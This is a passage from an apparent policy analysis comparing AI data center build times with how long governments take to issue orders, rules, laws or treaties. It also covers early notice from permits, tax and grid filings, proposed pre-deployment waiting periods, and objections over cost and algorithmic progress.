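Under Edelman and Ho's rough assumptions about chip speed and utilization, Colossus 2 could do 10²⁵ operations in a little over six hours. A cluster just at the old US threshold would need about a week. A developer that plans its training run has to notify the Commission earlier, but the Commission might still learn of a new data center only from the notice about the first model trained there. The advantage of the duty is that it applies to the developer wherever the chips are, so a lease or a refit doesn't affect it.

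The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, which the draft lacked. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the act on June 13, 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026, more than five years after the proposal. At the current growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI compute would grow more than 500-fold over a period that long.

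### Records that public bodies already hold

State and local offices often learn of a data center before there is any construction to photograph. The developers of Project Jupiter in New Mexico filed their air permit applications about a year before they planned to start the power plants. Permit filings can also come late, as in Mississippi, where xAI ran trailer-mounted turbines for months without a permit.

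Tax offices can also learn of planned data centers early, because tax incentives are valuable enough that developers have good reason to negotiate them before committing to a location. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model of a 100-megawatt US data center to estimate that losing typical state tax incentives would cost its owner $338 million over the site's life.

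Federal agencies may learn less about planned data centers than before, because the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* directs them to exempt more of these projects from environmental review. It also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review.

These offices collect their records to control pollution, plan the grid or manage tax revenue, and the records are scattered among hundreds of them. A national government that wanted earlier notice could start by gathering the records that already exist.

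Requests to connect to the grid are the largest of these sources and the least selective. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, made speculative requests harder to file. Applicants must prove that they control the land and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, so officials can spot duplicates. They must pay at least $100,000 for a study, which is trivial for a data center worth $10 billion over its life but expensive for someone filing many requests without a customer. The bill also requires them to accept power cuts in grid emergencies, which matters only to companies that expect to operate.

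Speculative filings slowed afterward, but the backlog did not clear. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that requests from large users across the US roughly doubled, from over half a terawatt in December 2025 to over a terawatt in June 2026.

Some local governments can also act quickly. By April 2026, at least 12 states had bills to freeze new data center construction, and four Indiana counties had enacted freezes. Freezes pass most easily where there is little construction to stop. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no projects past an early stage in the places affected. When Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there.

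### Build times against decision times

In the hypothetical data center example from earlier sections, the government had 12 months to decide and act. Real decisions have taken from three months to more than five years.

| Decision | Counted from | Counted to | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey under the 2023 order | Order signed, October 2023 | Survey sent, January 2024 | 3 |
| US rule on cluster reports | Order signed, October 2023 | Order revoked, January 2025 | 15, unfinished |
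| EU AI Act, adoption | Proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
| Paris climate agreement | Governments agree to negotiate, December 2011 | In force, November 2016 | 59 |

The three-month figure for an order excludes drafting time. The 15-month figure for a rule is a minimum because BIS had not finished the rule.

The next table subtracts these times from three build times. The shortest, four months, is roughly what xAI needed for the first Colossus. The other two, one year and 3.6 years, are the ends of the range that Epoch AI gave in November 2025 for the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Each cell gives the usable window in months, assuming the government notices the site on the first day and starts work at once.

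| Decision (months needed) | 4-month build | 1-year build | 3.6-year build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue an order (3) | 1 | 9 | 40 |
| Write a rule (15) | −11 | −3 | 28 |
| Pass a law (38) | −34 | −26 | 5 |
| Pass a law and start enforcing it (63) | −59 | −51 | −20 |
| Agree a treaty (59) | −55 | −47 | −16 |

An order is the only measure a government could complete during a four-month build, and the order in this example led to a survey, not a restriction. A law that took as long as the EU's would come into force before the slowest site opened, but it could not be enforced until 20 months after the opening.

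Most sites fall between the extremes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US data center takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips. A government that began acting at approval would have 21 months left after issuing an order and nine after issuing a rule, but a law would come 14 months after the chips started running.

Governments can sometimes move faster than this. The US and Russia took about 21 months from the start of talks on the New START arms treaty in 2009 to its entry into force, though they were replacing an earlier treaty and had decades of practice. Export controls can skip the usual comment period. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported on an interim final rule.

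A government can issue a rule quickly and then withdraw it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on exports of AI chips. On May 13, two days before some of the requirements were due to start, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported in March that the department had withdrawn a draft of another chip rule.

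A government does much better if it finishes the slow work before any particular site appears. If the 2024 proposal had been in force when xAI started on Colossus, BIS could have had answers within the 30 days allowed, with about three months of the four-month build left. But it would also have needed the legal power to act on them, which the proposal did not provide.

### Windows created by law

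Some proposals from 2026 would give officials a fixed period to act regardless of how the developer got its compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The legislation would also include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

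The wait would start once the stronger model exists, so it would work equally well whether a company built a campus, rented one or improved its algorithms. But two or three months is no longer than it took to send out a survey under the 2023 order. Officials could use the time to test the model, but they could stop something dangerous only with powers they already had, so the blocking power in Amodei's outline matters as much as the wait.

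The June 2026 order offers a shorter window. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

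Even this voluntary window was slow to set up. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump canceled a signing event in May because he disliked the text. He signed the order on June 2, and agencies then had 60 days to design the arrangement. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

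The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further and pause advanced AI development.

### False alarms, costs and better software

Some warnings will be false alarms. In June 2025, for example, APR Energy announced a possible 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with a first phase planned for early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news of the campus a year later.

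A duty to report clusters would screen out most such projects, because a company without chips or a customer has no planned cluster to report. Quarterly reports would also reveal a delay within about three months. If a safety duty begins when the computers start, instead of on a fixed date, it will still begin at the right time when a project is late.

Cost is a stronger objection when the government makes builders wait. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a three-month delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site about $178 million, and a one-year delay costs about $543 million, more than 5% of the site's value. Delays could also lead builders to go elsewhere. The US is one of the two most attractive of the model's ten countries, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

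Giving notice costs far less than waiting. BIS expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies and estimated that their reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Even at $500 an hour, that is $2.5 million, about 1.4% of the cost of one three-month delay at one site. An American company could not have avoided reporting by moving abroad, because the proposal also covered the foreign branches of US firms. Amodei's wait would cost more than a report, but the data center could keep serving customers during it.

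The hardest objection to answer is that better software can substitute for more compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer that adds no chips would have the equivalent of about 2.5 times its original compute after a year.

In reply, the article argues that a compute threshold should only pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that regulators should keep updating it. The 2024 proposal had a separate trigger for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, which would have applied even to a developer that built no new facilities. But a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only about 6 × 10²⁴ after three years of such progress, which is below even the EU's threshold.

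BIS expected its updates to limit the number of companies covered, which suggests it would raise the thresholds as the industry grew. Keeping up with better algorithms would instead mean lowering the thresholds, which would bring in more companies each year. A waiting period like Amodei's avoids this problem because it depends on how capable the model is, but someone has to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last.
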